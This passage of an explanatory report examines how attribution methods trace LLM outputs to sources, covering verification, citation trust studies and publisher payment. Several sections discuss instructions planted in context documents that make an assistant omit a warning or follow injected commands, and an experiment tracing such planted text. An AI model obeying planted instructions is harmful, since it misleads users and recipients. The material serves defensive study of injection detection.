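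Planted text can also make the assistant leave something out, such as a warning about a delay. Ana can't trace a missing sentence to a source, so checking the draft's claims one by one may not reveal the omission. Having the assistant rewrite the draft without the supplier's page would be safer, and comparing the two versions might show her what was missing.

If the draft passes the check, only people Ana trusts could have influenced it. They may still have made mistakes, and the assistant may have misread what they wrote.

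### Checking whether a statement is true

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution can help a model catch its own errors. They expected a statement to be less likely to be accurate if the passages that led to it don't support it. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. They then checked each answer as follows:

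1. ContextCite scored every sentence in the context, using 256 runs of the model.
2. The program kept the k highest-scoring sentences. For HotpotQA, it kept every short document that contained one of them.
3. The model combined the question and its answer into a single statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
4. The model read the text that the program had kept and said whether one could conclude that the statement was correct.

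The probability of "yes" was the verification score. The researchers measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones when the model read the selected text and when the same model read the entire context. The selected text gave substantially better results on both sets of questions.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from attribution, because the selected text was also much shorter, and models often overlook relevant sentences in a long context. A fairer comparison would have given the model equally short text picked by a search engine for the same statement.

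Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had the model answer the questions again from only the highest-scoring text. They kept the top 2 to 16 sentences for HotpotQA, again with the documents around them, and the top 8 to 128 for Natural Questions. The new answers matched the reference answers better on average, but answers to individual questions could get worse. If the model overlooked the crucial sentence the first time, that sentence may get a low score and so be left out the second time.

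In both experiments, attribution identifies the text that led to a statement but does not show that the statement is true. The reader still has to check that the text supports the statement and that the text is correct. The verification prompt checks only for support. It works as a test of accuracy here because the contexts came from Wikipedia, where most statements are correct. If Ana's minutes gave the wrong launch date, the model would correctly trace the date to the minutes, confirm that the minutes support it, and approve a false statement.

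A true statement can also fail the check. If the model learned the date during training, the highest-scoring sentences may be unrelated to the date and therefore not support it.

### Finding the document behind a bad answer

When an answer is clearly wrong, a contributive report can help find the file that caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by planting instructions in documents, keeping the cases in which the model followed them, and checking how highly ContextCite ranked the planted text.

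| Planted text | Model | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Optimised by a program to cause a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Optimised by a program to carry any instruction | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers summarise these results as a success rate of more than 95%. That is about right for all the cases combined, but most of those cases come from the test with the best result.

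ContextCite did worse when the planted text changed only a small part of the answer. In one case, a planted instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, when describing a 9-ball champion. Most of the answer still came from the genuine article, so the instruction wasn't the highest-scoring sentence. Scoring only the words about 10-ball would probably have worked better.

In another apparent failure, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused this topic even without the planted text, so ContextCite may have found a real cause.

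These tests assume that someone has already noticed a problem. Every answer has a highest-scoring sentence, so a high rank doesn't show that there was an attack. Telling attacks from normal use is harder, and GIF achieved an AUROC of only 0.75 when doing this on agent runs.

Tracing a bad answer to a training document is harder still. In Li and colleagues' test with invented encyclopedia articles, even the best method missed the source about half the time. A second method, which needs no training on answers with known sources, combines text search with the model's internal vectors. It ranked a correct document in its top ten 42% of the time, slightly more often than the best ordinary search.

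A miss matters less here than when sharing a draft, because the person searching can usually detect it. Ana removes the suspected file and runs the assistant again. If the error is still there, either she removed the wrong file or another file contains the same error, so she keeps looking.

### How readers respond to citations

Source reports can help only readers who look at them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verify some of its answers, 14 said they verify all of them, and 39 said they verify none.

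Researchers seem to find less checking when they observe people's behavior directly. In a user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time on ChatGPT, the highest rates of any chatbot in the study. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that checking depended mainly on how much people already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer. Readers who trust chatbots by default may therefore not check even a doubtful answer.

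Citations can make people trust an answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were either links that a web search had found for the answer or random links taken from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

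The paper is best known for reporting that even random citations raise trust, but its evidence for this is weak. In the main regression, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so the net gain from random citations was only about 0.13. The researchers don't report a test that directly compares all the answers with random citations to those with none. They also seem to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

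Ding and colleagues also found that participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations, which here meant hovering over a number to see the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Because they chose what to check, this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. They may have checked the answers they already doubted, as the researchers' theory predicts.

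A larger experiment gives better evidence that people overlook bad links. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Of these participants, 785 saw AI answers with reference links and 814 saw the same answers without them. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale.

Within the group that saw links, some answers had one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was 0.02 points lower, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but this doesn't seem to have helped them notice the bad links. The researchers replaced only one link in each of these answers, so the result doesn't show that people would accept an answer whose references were all invented.

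Warren and colleagues also found only small effects when they showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons, some showed how confident the chatbot was, and some had neither. On a 5-point accuracy scale, participants rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, so they could barely tell the two apart. Answers with source icons averaged 3.79, which wasn't reliably higher than any other version. Participants trusted answers with source icons more than those with a confidence percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations. Such differences largely disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing the icons.

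What a report shows can affect how many errors people catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI answers about three science articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. People given the paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article, with about the same accuracy. People given the explanations were also fast, but they missed more errors.

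Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

It therefore seems best to show the relevant passage next to the statement, so that readers can check facts without opening a link or trusting a summary. Before someone shares an output, a program should compare the sources' permissions with the list of recipients, because many senders won't check the permissions themselves.

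### Credit and payment

Publishers also want source reports, because fewer people visit the websites an answer came from when an AI search engine answers the question directly. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate by Seer Interactive that people click on ordinary search results 62% less often when Google shows an AI answer.

Part of this difference may come from the kinds of searches that get AI answers. Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches and found AI answers for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. People who search for a particular website nearly always click, so searches without AI answers would have a higher click rate even if AI answers had no effect on clicking.

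Shapley values can be used to divide payments among publishers according to their contributions, but they can reward copying. Suppose two websites report the same fact and each gets half of a payment. If one of them publishes a second copy under another name, its owner has two of the three equal sources and gets two thirds. MaxShapley, which credits sources for supporting an answer's key points, has the same problem unless the search engine merges the copies first.

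Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, suggest prioritizing the oldest of several similar sources. This removes the reward for copying, but a journalist who independently confirmed a story a day later might get nothing.

They also object to the search for a single definition of attribution, because people want different things from it. A novelist may want money, while an academic may let a model use a paper for free as long as it cites the paper. A programmer may care whether a model reused an algorithm, even if all the code is different. Readers may prefer a simple answer, while the people who wrote the sources would like quotations included so that the answer doesn't misrepresent them.

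Wührl and colleagues describe three criteria that an agreement could use:

- The output resembles the work.
- The work influenced the model's behaviour.
- The developer used the work at all, in training or afterwards.

Suppose a model suggests a plot much like that of a novel in its training data. Under the first criterion, the novelist gets credit. Under the second, the novelist may get none if the model learned the plot from reviews of the book. Under the third, the novelist gets credit even when the model is only correcting someone's grammar. More accurate measurements wouldn't settle which criterion is fair.

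Under the framework, the parties therefore negotiate the choice. They identify who has a stake in a particular use, agree on what attribution should achieve, and then choose what to attribute, by which criterion and in what order to show the sources. Wührl and colleagues give the example of a deal between ProRata, which runs an AI answer service, and an organisation representing 99% of the Danish news industry. The service retrieves news articles to write its answers, and ProRata's website promises content partners half of the company's revenue. The publishers accepted the terms, but these may not suit the journalists who write the articles.

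Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that the result of negotiation may reflect the parties' power more than their interests. Their objection to a single definition is convincing for deciding payment, but it matters less for deciding what can be shared. If Chloe may not read the budget, the company's permissions already settle that the draft must not depend on it.

### One draft and three reports

Suppose the retriever gave Ana's assistant ten files: the minutes, the client's message, the supplier's page, the budget and six others. Chloe is allowed to read all of them except the budget. The company trained the model only on public data, and Ana's request contains nothing confidential. She has three reports on the draft, and the company has tested the method behind each one on earlier drafts with known sources.

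| Report | Files listed | Miss rate | Unused files left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own citations | Minutes, message | 30% | 95% |
| Scores with a calibrated cutoff | Minutes, message, supplier's page, two others | 1% | 50% |
| Everything the retriever returned | All ten | 0% | 0% |

Ana needs only the citations to check the launch date. She opens the cited minutes and finds the date, so it doesn't matter which other files the report missed. If she thinks someone may have changed the date since the meeting, she should search for newer files.

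The citations don't include the budget, but they aren't reliable enough for deciding whether Chloe may see the draft. Suppose half of 1,000 similar drafts use the budget. With a miss rate of 30%, the citations omit it for 150 of those 500 drafts, as well as for 475 of the 500 drafts that don't use it. So when the budget is missing from the citations, the chance that the draft used it is 150 in 625, or 24%.

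The calibrated scores omit the budget for 5 of the 500 drafts that use it and for 250 of the drafts that don't. This draft is one of those 255, so the chance that it used the budget is 5 in 255, or about 2%. Ana might accept that risk for a price that will soon be public, but not for people's salaries.

She can avoid the risk altogether by having the assistant write the draft again without the budget. The retriever's list then contains nine files, all of which Chloe may read, so the longest report is good enough. If the new draft is as useful as the old one, she has little reason to accept even a 2% risk.

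To make sure that no outsider influenced the draft, Ana should leave out the supplier's page as well. The page appears in the calibrated scores, though not in the citations. She should leave it out even if it appeared in neither, because the 1% miss rate was measured on ordinary files and might not apply to a page that someone had tampered with. If the email needs the supplier's delivery time, Ana can phone the supplier and add it herself.

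Suppose Ana sends the original draft anyway, and the client replies that the delivery time is wrong. The calibrated scores are now the most useful report, because they include the supplier's page and are shorter than the full list. Ana removes the page and runs the assistant again. If the wrong delivery time is still in the draft, she tries removing the other files in that report, and then the rest of the ten.

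If one of the other files is a market study whose publisher charges by how much each answer uses it, none of the three lists is enough to calculate the bill. The company and the publisher first have to agree on what counts as use and how to divide the payment.
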